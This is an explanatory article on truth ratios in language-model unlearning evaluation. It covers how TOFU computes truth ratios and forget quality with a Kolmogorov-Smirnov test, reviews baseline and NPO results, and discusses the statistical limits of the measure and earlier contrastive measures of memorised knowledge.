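# Truth ratios as a measure of forgetting in language models

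## How a truth ratio is computed

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. With language models, the systems behind chatbots, the data may be a private person's details, a copyrighted book or instructions for something dangerous. A truth ratio is one way to test whether the change worked. It compares the probability the model gives a reworded correct answer with the probability it gives plausible wrong ones. If the model has forgotten the fact, the true answer should be about as likely as a similarly worded false one. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version, along with a benchmark of the same name, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning.

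### What unlearning aims at

The sure way to remove data from a model is to delete it from the training set and retrain from scratch. This is too expensive to be practical for large models (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*), so unlearning methods mostly adjust the trained model instead. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses training on the unwanted examples, so that each update makes the recorded answer less likely.

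A request to unlearn divides the training data into a forget set, which holds the examples the model should forget, and a retain set, which holds the rest. A model trained only on the retain set is called the retain model. It serves as the reference because an unlearned model should behave the way the retain model does. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared code base for unlearning methods and metrics, describes the aim as erasing the influence that comes only from the forget set while keeping the model useful for everything else.

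No retain model exists for a large commercial model. Building one would require the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid, and outside auditors, as Qiu and colleagues note, cannot access the proprietary training data anyway. Benchmark designers avoid these problems by working at a smaller scale. They teach a model a small set of new facts, choose some of them to be unlearned, and train a retain model on the rest, which takes little compute.

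Reading a model's replies is not enough to tell whether the facts are gone. Maini and colleagues give several reasons: the same answer can be worded many ways, a model may refuse to talk about a person while the information stays in its weights, and an unlearning method may have changed the output for only one phrasing of a question. They also describe an "illusion of forgetting", in which the model's top reply is now wrong but the probability of the old answer has not changed. A score based on probabilities can detect this when a comparison of written replies would miss it. Such a score is still a heuristic, and Maini and colleagues cite a result that in some settings nobody can audit unlearning at all, even with a record of the whole training run.

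### The probability of a whole answer

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To score an existing answer, an evaluator runs the model over the question followed by the answer and records the probability of each answer token given everything before it. The model generates no text in this procedure, which is usually called teacher forcing. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how knowledge passes from training data to model outputs, uses it.

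The probability of the whole answer is the product of those readings. For a question q and an answer a with n tokens, in the notation of Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, a study of facts that models encode but do not express:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

If an answer has three tokens and the model gives them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the answer's probability is 0.36.

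Multiplying token probabilities penalises longer answers, because each factor is below 1 and every extra token makes the product smaller. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that raw scores can favour short options for this reason. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.8, an answer of five tokens has probability 0.33, one of ten tokens 0.11 and one of twenty about 0.01, even though the model fits all three equally well per token.

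The usual repair is to take the nth root:

Pnorm(a | q) = P(a | q)^(1/n)

This is the length-normalised probability, the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Software usually computes it by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities and exponentiating the result. It is 0.71 for the three-token answer above and 0.8 for the answers of five, ten and twenty tokens. TOFU normalises by token count, but Qian and colleagues also test dividing the log-probability by the number of characters and, separately, subtracting the log-probability the answer would have without the question.

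Because of the root, a length-normalised probability is not the chance that the model will produce the answer, and the values for competing answers can add up to more than 1. Qian and colleagues give the same caution about their own normalised scores.

Length normalisation also dilutes the effect of the tokens that carry the fact. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, of which nine are routine wording with probability 0.95 each and only the last carries the fact. If the model gives the true last token a probability of 0.90, the answer scores 0.94. With a false last token of probability 0.01, it still scores 0.60. The true token is ninety times as likely as the false one, yet the false answer scores nearly two-thirds as high as the true one. Long answers with little factual content therefore tend to produce truth ratios closer to 1 than the probabilities of the factual tokens would suggest.

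### The TOFU data

TOFU consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 fictitious authors. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote the pairs from a list of attributes such as birthplace, birth year, gender, genre, awards and the parents' occupations. The prompt included instructions to write detailed, self-contained answers and to use the author's full name in every question.

Nobody had written about TOFU's invented authors before the dataset existed, so a model can only have learned about them from fine-tuning, the extra round of training in which Maini and colleagues taught it the 4,000 pairs. With real material, it is harder to say where the forget set ends. Qiu and colleagues give the example of a model that must unlearn the Harry Potter novels, where it is unclear whether the model should also lose what fan wikis and blogs say about them. If it still answers correctly after unlearning, it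 might have kept the books or might be drawing on the blogs. Using invented authors also makes the retain model practical to train, since it needs only a fine-tuning run that leaves out the forget set. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) treats such a model as an approximation of the ideal outcome.

Maini and colleagues first had GPT-4 invent 50 authors using a looser prompt. Most of the birth years fell between 1970 and 1980, with a heavy concentration in 1975, and the book titles often used words like "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers". A model could have guessed many such answers without remembering any of the authors. For the final version, the researchers fixed each author's attributes in advance and seeded the book titles with keywords from a public dataset of real books.

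Some answers can still be guessed. GPT-4 was prompted to choose a name that suited the author's birthplace, gender and year of birth, so the name in the question is a clue to the country. A model that was never trained on an author may therefore give the right birthplace a higher probability than a wrong one.

The dataset has also been public since January 2024, so it could have been in the original training data of newer models. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) tests two of them before any fine-tuning, using ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's reply. Qwen2.5-7B scores 0.44 and Gemma2-9B 0.37, compared with 0.44 and 0.36 for the two models in the original TOFU experiments. These scores give no sign of earlier exposure but cannot rule it out, because the developers have not disclosed their training data.

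Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B has a ROUGE score of 0.36 and the smaller Phi-1.5 has 0.44, even though neither model has seen the TOFU authors. Fine-tuning raises these scores to 0.98 and 0.87. The starting scores may be this high because, as Dorna and colleagues observe, ROUGE can reflect sentence patterns instead of facts on TOFU's wordy answers. This is another reason to use a measure that compares true and false versions of the same sentence.

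The benchmark offers three forget sets, each made of complete authors. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), which tests a newer unlearning method on TOFU, gives the counts:

| Share to forget | Authors | Questions in the forget set | Questions in the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 40 | 3,960 |
| 5% | 10 | 200 | 3,800 |
| 10% | 20 | 400 | 3,600 |

The documentation in the benchmark's GitHub repository, hosted by locuslab, describes the entries of each forget set as belonging to "a single author". That cannot be right with 20 questions per author, so the counts in the table are the ones to use.

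Maini and colleagues also require that the computation an unlearning method uses grow in proportion to the size of the forget set. Without some such limit, the task would be trivial, because retraining on the retain set would solve it perfectly.

### Why a paraphrase and five wrong answers

The simplest ratio would set the recorded answer against one wrong answer. TOFU departs from it on both sides.

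The recorded answer's probability is a poor measure of what the model knows because the model trained on that exact wording. During fine-tuning, Maini and colleagues minimise the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens. This is the negative logarithm of the answer's length-normalised probability, which a truth ratio uses, so fine-tuning raises that probability for one particular wording. A high value could then reflect a memorised string as much as a known fact. Conversely, an unlearning method that targets the recorded sentence could lower its probability but leave the fact available in any other wording.

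TOFU uses a GPT-4 paraphrase of the correct answer because Maini and colleagues want the ratio to detect models that no longer reproduce the training text but still favour correct responses over incorrect ones. The question keeps its wording from training. Dorna and colleagues see a risk of overfitting in reusing the training questions, so they paraphrase them in their own experiments.

On the other side of the ratio, using a single wrong answer would make the score depend on which one was chosen. For example, romance is a popular genre, so a model with no training on a given author might well assign it a higher probability than the author's true genre. An obscure genre would bias the score in the opposite direction. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write five wrong answers per question and averaged their probabilities. Each wrong answer keeps the general sentence pattern of the correct one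 but changes the facts, so that differences in probability come as much as possible from content rather than style.

### The formula and a worked example

The truth ratio for one question is

R = (average Pnorm of the five wrong answers) ÷ (Pnorm of the paraphrased answer)

The average on top is an ordinary arithmetic mean. Each of the six answers has its own length correction before it enters the formula.

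Maini and colleagues give an example about an invented novelist, Carmen Montenegro. The question is "What genre of books does Carmen Montenegro predominantly write in?" They trained the model on the answer "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." The paraphrase is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction", and the one wrong answer they print ends in "Romance" instead. Without the length correction, "Historical Fiction" would be at a disadvantage because it probably takes more tokens than "Romance".

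The probabilities below are made up for illustration, as are the last four genres.

| Genre at the end of the sentence | Role | Length-normalised probability |
|---|---|---|
| Historical Fiction | Paraphrased answer | 0.80 |
| Romance | Wrong answer | 0.50 |
| Mystery | Wrong answer | 0.45 |
| Science Fiction | Wrong answer | 0.40 |
| Fantasy | Wrong answer | 0.35 |
| Horror | Wrong answer | 0.30 |

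The five wrong answers sum to 2.00, so their average is 0.40. Dividing by 0.80 gives R = 0.5. (The six values together come to 2.80, which would be impossible for true probabilities of competing answers and is harmless for length-normalised ones.)

An R below 1 means that the paraphrased correct answer is more likely, per token, than the wrong answers are on average. Here it is twice as likely. At R = 1 they are equally likely, and above 1 the wrong answers are more likely. The name is a little misleading, since a higher truth ratio means that the correct answer is less likely relative to the wrong ones. Some later papers invert the fraction or define it differently, so a reported value is hard to interpret without its formula.

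Suppose the model is then made to unlearn the Montenegro questions, and the paraphrase drops to 0.42 while the wrong answers still average 0.40. R rises to 0.95 because the model now barely favors historical fiction over the alternatives, which is the change the ratio is meant to detect.

Because the top of the fraction is an average, R can hide a wrong answer with a high probability. If one wrong answer had probability 0.90 and the other four had 0.20 each, the average would be 0.34 and R would be 0.43. That is lower than in the first example and looks like firmer knowledge, although one wrong answer is now more probable than the true one.

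The scale is also not symmetric around 1, because R cannot fall below 0 but has no upper limit. R is 0.5 when the correct answer is twice as likely as the wrong ones, and 2 when the wrong answers are twice as likely as the correct one. The same strength of preference therefore puts R twice as far from 1 when it favors the wrong answers.

### What TOFU does with the ratio

TOFU puts the ratio to work in two places: on data the model should keep, and on the forget set.

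On the data to keep, a good model should favour the truth, so R should be low. Maini and colleagues convert it into a score that rises with quality:

max(0, 1 − R)

The Montenegro example would score 0.5. An R of 0.1 scores 0.9, and any R of 1 or more scores 0, however far the wrong answers are ahead. High scores are hard to reach. In the earlier ten-token calculation, the model gave the true token ninety times the probability of the false one, yet the false sentence's value was still 0.64 of the true one's, which would give a score of only 0.36. A middling truth-ratio score on retained data therefore does not prove that a model gives true and false answers similar probabilities.

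TOFU combines this converted ratio with the probability of the correct answer and ROUGE-L recall to measure model utility, which is how much of the model's ability survives unlearning. Maini and colleagues compute all three metrics on three sets of questions, ordered from closest to the forgotten authors to furthest from them: the retain set, real authors, and world facts. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025), which proposes another unlearning method, lists 400 questions for the retain set in this evaluation, 100 for real authors, and 117 for world facts.

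The real-author and world-fact questions are scored slightly differently. For the probability score, Maini and colleagues treat them as multiple choice and divide the correct answer's probability by the total for all the options. For the truth ratio, these questions have no paraphrased answer, so the original correct answer goes in the denominator and four wrong answers go in the numerator, according to *Replay What Matters* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to unlearning. Using the original answer probably does little harm, since TOFU's fine-tuning didn't repeatedly train the model on one fixed wording of those facts.

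Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, from three measures on each of three sets (nine divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals). Maini and colleagues chose the harmonic mean so that one very low score would pull the result down sharply. If eight of the scores are 0.9 and the ninth is 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.81 and the harmonic mean is 0.48. Model utility therefore drops substantially when a method wrecks the model's knowledge of real authors, for example, even if the other scores stay high.

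Maini and colleagues leave R unconverted on the forget set because no single value is right for a successfully unlearned model on every question. A model never trained on text about Carmen Montenegro may still assign a higher probability to romance than to historical fiction as her genre, and it may predict another unfamiliar author's birthplace from the name. They therefore compute R for every question in the forget set with both the unlearned model and the retain model, and judge forgetting by how closely the two sets of values agree. They call the result of this comparison forget quality.

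## The view that the ratio should match a retrained model's

Forget quality depends on a strict definition of forgetting, under which nobody should be able to tell the unlearned model apart from the retain model. If the retain model's R for a question is 0.6, the unlearned model's R should be near 0.6 too, and pushing it up to 1 or 2 would be a mistake.

Overshooting the retain model's ratio can reveal the fact that was meant to be forgotten. Suppose an unlearned model assigns an author's true birthplace a far lower probability than any comparable city. The model will never name the birthplace when asked, but anyone who compares the probabilities can identify it, because it is the one unusually unlikely city. A model that matches the retain model leaves no such trace. Maini and colleagues therefore treat any detectable difference from the retain model as a sign of privacy leakage. Zhang,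 Lin and colleagues (2024) likewise hold in *Negative Preference Optimization* that unlearning should both stop a model from producing the unwanted content and make it indistinguishable from a retrained one.

### Why the whole distribution has to match

Averaging R over the forget set can hide large differences between models. A retain model might have R = 0.6 on half the questions, where the names offer clues, and 1.2 on the other half, where it tends to guess wrong. Its average would be 0.9, the same as that of an unlearned model with R = 0.9 on every question. For this reason Maini and colleagues reject the Wilcoxon test and the paired t-test, which compare medians or means.

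They also explain why they test the truth ratio and not one of their other two metrics. Raw probabilities vary for reasons unrelated to forgetting. Two retain models trained with different random seeds can assign different probabilities to the same forget-set answer, although neither has seen it. A ratio cancels any difference that affects true and false answers alike. For example, if one model gives both answers a probability of 0.4 and another gives both 0.2, R is 1 in each case. Similar ROUGE scores do not show that two models behave similarly, because two replies can share the same low score and have nothing else in common.

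The NeurIPS 2023 Machine Unlearning Challenge, a research competition, used a more thorough method than TOFU. It compared unlearned and retrained models separately on each data point, and its guidelines called for more than 500 copies of the model so that every point had a distribution of outputs. Maini and colleagues thought this would take too much computation for language models. TOFU instead pools the questions, which requires only one unlearned model and one retain model.

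### How the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test works

The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two sets of numbers without assuming that either follows a particular curve. For any threshold t, the evaluator finds the share of the unlearned model's ratios that are at or below t, and the same share for the retain model. As t increases, each share climbs in steps from 0 to 1. Statisticians call the resulting curve an empirical cumulative distribution function. The test statistic D is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

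D = max over t of |F_unlearned(t) − F_retain(t)|

In a made-up forget set of five questions, the unlearned model's ratios are 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1, and the retain model's are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2.

| Threshold t | Share of unlearned model's ratios at or below t | Share of retain model's ratios at or below t | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
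| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gap is widest at t = 0.6, so D = 0.6.

The evaluator then converts D into a p-value: the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios were random samples from the same distribution. Large accidental gaps are common in small samples and rare in big ones, so the calculation has to include the sample sizes. For samples of n and m values, *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives the standard steps:

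λ = D × √(nm / (n + m))

p = 2 × (e^(−2λ²) − e^(−8λ²) + e^(−18λ²) − …)

In TOFU both models answer the same questions, so n = m and 2λ² equals nD². Unless D is very small, the first term dominates, which leaves the approximation in *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026):

p ≈ 2 exp(−nD²)

This gives 0.33 for the five made-up questions, and counting all possible orderings of the ten values gives 0.36. With so few questions, even a gap of 0.6 could easily arise by chance.

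This p-value is the forget quality. TOFU uses the conventional threshold of 0.05. If p is below it, the evaluator concludes that the two models differ and that unlearning has failed. Zhang and colleagues call forgetting "significant" when p is above 0.05, which can confuse readers who know statistics, because a significant result normally has p below the threshold.

### What TOFU's own checks found

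Maini and colleagues illustrate the test with three comparisons:

| What they compared | p-value |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, both trained on the 90% retain set, on that same retain set | 0.9003 |
| One Llama-2-7B retain model on two sets of questions, the retain set and the 10% forget set | 1.097 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| A Llama-2-7B retain model and a Llama-2-7B trained on all the data, on the 10% forget set | 2.428 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

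Two different models trained on the same data look alike, and a model that has seen the forget set stands out clearly from one that has not. (The paper's appendix gives 1.10 × 10⁻¹⁹ for the last pair and attaches 2.43 × 10⁻¹⁹ to a model with random weights. Either number leads to the same conclusion.)

The appendix also compares retain models with three others on forget-set questions, and these results are less tidy:

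| Model compared with the retain model | 10% forget set | 5% forget set | 1% forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the data | 1.10 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 4.73 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 5.04 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Llama-2-7B before any fine-tuning | 0.0031 | 0.0297 | 0.1650 |
| Random weights | 2.43 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 2.96 × 10⁻¹³ | 5.04 × 10⁻⁴ |

Two of the three p-values in the middle row are below 0.05, although Maini and colleagues expected high values there and describe the two kinds of model as indistinguishable. The untuned model has no information about the forgotten authors, so a model can fail the test at their threshold without having any of the knowledge in question. The untuned model does lack the training on the other authors, which presumably teaches a model the usual form of TOFU's answers. Someone who accepts the definition can reply that the untuned model should fail, since an unlearned model is supposed to keep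 everything it learned from the retain set. But in that case, a low forget quality does not prove that the forgotten facts are still there.

### TOFU's baseline results

The first version of the TOFU paper, from January 2024, tested four unlearning methods on Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5. The first was gradient ascent. The second, gradient difference, adds ordinary training on retain-set examples, and the third, KL minimisation, penalises the model if its predictions on retain-set text drift from the original model's. The fourth, which the paper calls preference optimisation, trains the model to answer forget-set questions with phrases such as "I'm not sure".

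None of the methods worked. On the 1% forget set, model utility held up, but forget quality stayed below 0.001 for Phi-1.5 and never rose above 0.01 for Llama-2-7B. Doubling the training from five epochs (passes through the forget set) to ten did not raise Phi-1.5's forget quality above 0.05. On the 5% set, several final checkpoints had high forget quality but severe losses of utility. With preference optimisation and gradient difference, forget quality rose as utility collapsed, then fell as utility recovered.

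These figures are best treated as historical results. In a GitHub discussion titled *The implementation of Truth Ratio and Probability is different from the definition*, a user reported truth ratios on real authors and world facts that did not match the plots in the TOFU paper. One of the paper's authors replied that the team had fixed a bug in the original implementation, posted a corrected figure and promised to revise the paper. The user had asked about data used to calculate model utility, so the exchange does not show whether the bug also affected the forget-quality numbers.

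Later experiments showed that the failure on the 1% set was not a firm result, though most methods still struggled with larger forget sets. When Zhang and colleagues ran similar baselines on the chat version of Llama-2-7B, some passed 0.05 on the 1% set. Wang, Zi and colleagues (2024), in *RKLD*, a paper on another unlearning method, found that most methods passed on the 1% set and that most struggled on the 5% and 10% sets. Both groups trained for up to ten epochs and plotted each method at its peak forget quality, which is more generous than judging it at a fixed final checkpoint.

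### How negative preference optimisation changed the results

Zhang and colleagues traced the failures to gradient ascent. Its updates do not shrink once an answer becomes unlikely, so the model keeps moving away from its starting point and soon produces gibberish. On the 1% set, forget quality under gradient ascent peaked at the sixth update and then fell sharply.

Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts a technique for training models on human preferences between pairs of replies. NPO treats each forget-set answer as the rejected reply and leaves out the preferred one. The resulting update is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by a weight:

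W = 2P^β / (P^β + P₀^β)

Here P is the answer's current probability, P₀ is its probability before unlearning, and β is a setting. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 1, an answer that is a tenth as likely as before has a weight of 0.18. Zhang and colleagues proved, in the simplified case of logistic regression, that the distance from the starting model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

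On TOFU, three versions of NPO reached near-perfect forget quality on the 1% set. On the 5% set, only NPO-based methods scored above 0.05. On the 10% set, NPO combined with training on the retain set was the only method that passed and also kept most of its utility. With retuned weights, it also passed when Zhang and colleagues removed 50% or 90% of the data, with utility above 0.55. However, they still measured forget quality on questions from the standard 10% set.

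The researchers were surprised that training on the retain set raised forget quality as well as utility. Forget quality improved as they increased the weight on the retain set from 0 to 2, but it had dropped again by a weight of 5. They guess that retain-set training preserves the sentence patterns of TOFU answers while NPO removes the specific facts. This would fit the results for the untuned Llama-2-7B, which also lacked the facts but had not learned the patterns.

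These scores look somewhat better than they are, for two reasons. They come from each method's best epoch, and choosing that epoch requires a retain model to compare against, which a developer outside a benchmark would not have. Zhang and colleagues also averaged p-values over five seeds, and an average can pass when most runs fail. For example, four runs near 0 and one at 0.30 average to 0.06.

*Temper-Then-Tilt* reports each run separately. With Llama 3.1 8B on the 5% set, NPO scored 0.71, 0.87, 0.79, 0.97 and 0.63, with model utility between 0.59 and 0.67. Every run passed, so the NPO result does not depend on averaging, though here too the researchers had picked the settings that maximised forget quality. In the same experiment, RMU, which scrambles a model's internal representations of the forget set, scored between 0.39 and 0.63 with a utility of zero. TOFU reports forget quality alongside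 utility because a model that produces incoherent text can still pass the test.

The benchmark remains difficult for newer methods. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) tested GUARD-IT, the method it introduces, and fifteen configurations of training-based methods on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. GUARD-IT scored 0.77 and 0.92 on the 1% set. On the 5% set, no method tested both matched the retain model and kept full utility.

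### A different test under the same name

*SOUL* (2024), which applies second-order optimisation to unlearning, also reports "forget quality" on TOFU but defines it differently. It compares the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set with the same model's ratios on the retain set, without using a retain model. The score is 1 minus the p-value, so a larger difference counts as better forgetting.

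The fine-tuned model scores 0.36 on this measure before unlearning, and several unlearned models score 1.00. A perfect retain model would also score almost 1, because TOFU's second comparison above found p = 1.097 × 10⁻¹⁹ between its two sets of ratios. But so would a model whose ratios had moved far past the retain model's, since any large difference between the two sets gives a high score.

In a GitHub issue, LetheSec, in *About the evaluation metric of Forget Quality*, pointed out the discrepancy and rescored four models trained with SOUL's code using TOFU's test. All four failed:

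| Method | SOUL's score | D under TOFU's test | p under TOFU's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference, ordinary optimiser | 0.02 | 0.357 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Gradient difference, SOUL's optimiser | 1.00 | 0.333 | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| "I don't know" training, ordinary optimiser | 0.72 | 0.347 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| "I don't know" training, SOUL's optimiser | 0.92 | 0.327 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

This is one user's rerun with default settings, so the exact figures are less reliable than the published ones, but the two scores clearly cannot go in the same table of results. The rescoring also shows a limit of TOFU's test. Gradient difference left the forget-set answers with an average probability of 0.71 under the ordinary optimiser and 0.00005 under SOUL's. The first model had barely forgotten anything and the second gave the answers almost no probability, yet their values of D are nearly the same because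 D is an absolute gap and does not indicate which kind of failure occurred.

### How the verdict depends on the number of questions

For a given gap D between two models, p ≈ 2 exp(−nD²) falls exponentially as the number of questions n grows, so the same gap can pass on a small forget set and fail badly on a large one. The table shows p for a gap of 0.2 and the largest gap that still passes at 0.05.

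| Questions | p when D = 0.2 | Largest D that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (the 1% set) | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 200 (the 5% set) | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.135 |
| 300 (a sample of the 10% set) | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.11 |
| 400 (the full 10% set) | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.095 |

The row for 300 matters because Zhang and colleagues, following TOFU's setup, evaluate at most 300 randomly chosen questions per dataset.

TOFU's own checks show that a larger gap from the retain model can come with a larger p-value. The p-values imply that the untuned Llama-2-7B differed from the retain model by about 0.147 on the 10% set, 0.145 on the 5% set and 0.25 on the 1% set, yet it passed only on the 1% set. For the model trained on all the data, the gap was 0.38 on the 10% set and 0.45 on the 1% set, but the p-value on the 1% set was more than 10¹⁵ times as large.

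Comparing forget quality across forget sets of different sizes is therefore close to meaningless. Small forget sets may be easier to unlearn, but such comparisons don't show this, because the test would produce the same pattern if every method left the same gap everywhere. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* states that forget quality measures how detectable a difference is, not how big it is.

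The scale is also hard to read at both ends. With 200 questions, the lowest possible p-value is 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹⁹, which occurs when the two models' ratios do not overlap at all. (Four hundred values can be split into two groups of 200 in about 10¹¹⁹ ways, and only two of those completely separate the low values from the high ones.) *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) reports the base-10 logarithm of p instead, so the minimum is about −119 and the pass mark is −1.3. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) moved forget quality to an appendix because the values were so sensitive and often so low that comparisons were difficult.

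When p is high, small changes in D produce large changes in p. The NPO scores from 0.63 to 0.97 in *Temper-Then-Tilt* correspond to D values from 0.075 down to 0.05, a difference of five questions out of 200. Ranking two methods by scores of 0.7 and 0.9 would therefore mean treating noise as a real difference. Papers could avoid much of this problem by reporting D and n next to the p-value.

### Why passing the test does not show that two models match

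The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the evidence against the assumption that the two distributions are identical. A p-value above 0.05 means that the evidence was too weak to reject this assumption, which can happen because the models are alike or because there were too few questions to reveal the difference. On the 1% set, a method could pass after shrinking the gap from 0.45 to 0.30, a reduction of only a third.

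The test also assumes that the two samples are independent, but in TOFU both models answer the same questions. A question that is easy to guess lowers R in both models, which makes chance differences between them smaller than the formula assumes, so the p-values tend to be too high. Maini and colleagues' comparisons between retain models suggest this. Six of them gave p-values between 0.77 and 0.99, whereas p-values would be spread evenly from 0 to 1 if the test's assumptions held. This evidence is only suggestive because the six comparisons overlap. A permutation test that randomly swaps the two models' ratios within each question would account for the pairing.

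An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first chooses a tolerable gap, say 0.1, and then assumes that the true gap is at least that large. The unlearned model passes only if the data rule this out. Having few questions now rightly makes the test harder to pass.

TOFU's forget sets are too small for a strict version. A conservative 95% upper bound on the true gap, from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, is the observed D plus 0.47 for 40 questions, 0.21 for 200 and 0.15 for 400. With 40 questions, even a perfect observed match would not exclude a gap of 0.45, which TOFU found for a model that had forgotten nothing. Methods that use the pairing could do better, but the 1% set involves only two authors and cannot support strong conclusions under any test.

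The choice of tolerable gap also needs justification. It can naturally be judged against the differences between retain models, because an unlearned model can't reasonably be required to be closer to a retain model than another retain model is. In TOFU's checks, the models trained on 90% and 95% of the data differed by about 0.06 on the 200 questions that neither had seen. Measuring these differences properly takes several training runs. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) takes a step in that direction by training its own starting models for TOFU in the same way as OpenUnlearning's.

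### When there is no retain model

One objection is that the large commercial models where unlearning matters most have no retain model, so forget quality cannot be used to certify that any of them has forgotten someone's data.

Defenders of TOFU can answer that it was designed to test methods. Researchers use it to find out which methods give results similar to retraining, and developers then use those methods where they have no retrained model for comparison. This is a reasonable use of a benchmark, but it assumes that a method works the same way on facts from pretraining, which may have appeared in thousands of documents, as on facts from five epochs of fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues list the restriction to fine-tuned facts among TOFU's limitations.

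A substitute reference might help, and TOFU's checks suggest which kinds would work. The 90% and 95% retain models were nearly interchangeable, so the reference does not have to be trained on exactly the same retain set. An older checkpoint, saved before the model was trained on the data, is more convenient but less promising. The untuned Llama-2-7B is such a checkpoint, and it failed against the retain model on both larger forget sets, so a developer who used it as the target would be aiming at the wrong distribution.

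### Matching the distribution without matching the questions

The test does not account for which ratio belongs to which question. Suppose the retain model's R is 1.2 for Carmen Montenegro's genre, because the model leans towards romance, and 0.6 for another author's birthplace, which can be guessed from the name. An unlearned model with 0.6 for the genre and 1.2 for the birthplace has the same two values, so D is 0 and p is 1. Yet this model still favours historical fiction and can no longer guess the birthplace from the name, which any model could do.

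Although a perfect swap is unlikely, errors in opposite directions are plausible. Georgiev, Park and colleagues describe how, during unlearning with a method called SCRUB, data points reach, at different times, the values they would have under retraining, and then overshoot them. Wherever the run stops, some points have not moved far enough and others have moved too far. These errors can partly cancel in a pooled distribution.

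Maini and colleagues have a fair reason for not requiring a match on every question. Two retain models trained with different seeds will also have different ratios on individual questions, so even retraining would not produce an exact match. An evaluator would need many retain models to know how much variation is normal for each question, which is the 500-copy procedure that Maini and colleagues had ruled out.

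A compromise between the two would take less compute. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* plots each forget-set question as a dot, with the negative log-likelihood of its answer under the retain model on one axis and under the unlearned model on the other. An evaluator could draw the same plot for truth ratios and add a second plot that compares two retain models trained with different seeds. If the unlearned model's dots scatter more widely around the diagonal than those in the second plot, it has failed to match the retain model on individual questions, regardless of its forget quality. This test requires one extra fine-tuning run on the retain set and would catch the Montenegro swap.

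## The view that the ratio measures how much the model still knows

The truth ratio can also test what a model knows, without a retain model. A model that knows Carmen Montenegro's genre should give the true answer a higher probability than close alternatives, even if it would never give that answer in a reply. On this reading, a much higher probability for the true answer means the fact is still in the model, and a ratio near 1 means it is gone.

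This view is appealing because a model can know a lot that its replies don't show. Dorna and colleagues cite an experiment in which rewording the questions raised scores as much as tenfold for models that had supposedly unlearned the material.

### Earlier measures that compare true and false

The idea is older than unlearning benchmarks. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) wanted to know whether a language model had memorised secrets in its training data, such as credit card numbers. They rejected raw probability as a measure because any decent model of English gives a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. A fair test has to compare the secret with alternatives of the same form.

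They therefore planted a random sequence, which they call a canary, in the training data. One was "The random number is 281265017". After training, they ranked it by probability among all the sequences they might have planted instead, and defined its exposure as

exposure = log₂(number of possible sequences) − log₂(rank of the canary)

With a billion possible numbers, a canary in first place has an exposure of about 30, and one in the middle of the ranking has an exposure of 1. A small model trained on financial news ranked the planted number first, about 15 times as likely as the runner-up, which differed by one digit. But the planted number began with 2, and the model's most likely first digit was 0, so a user who let the model complete the sentence with its top choices would not have seen the secret. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses exposure because comparing likelihoods can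 reveal slight memorisation when the model's replies show none.

Unlike some of TOFU's facts, random digits are impossible to guess, so any preference for the planted number must come from training.

Dong, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Factual Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models*, state the premise outright: a model has learned a fact if and only if it scores the right fact higher than possible false ones. Their contrastive knowledge assessment (CKA) is also a ratio:

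CKA = (P(o | s, r) + α) ÷ (average of P(o | s, r′) + α)

Here s is the subject of the fact, o is the answer, r is the true relation between them, r′ is a false relation and α is a smoothing constant. The researchers wrote three false versions of each relation and counted a fact as wrongly stored if its score was below 1. By this standard, about half of the sampled facts were wrong in T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters.

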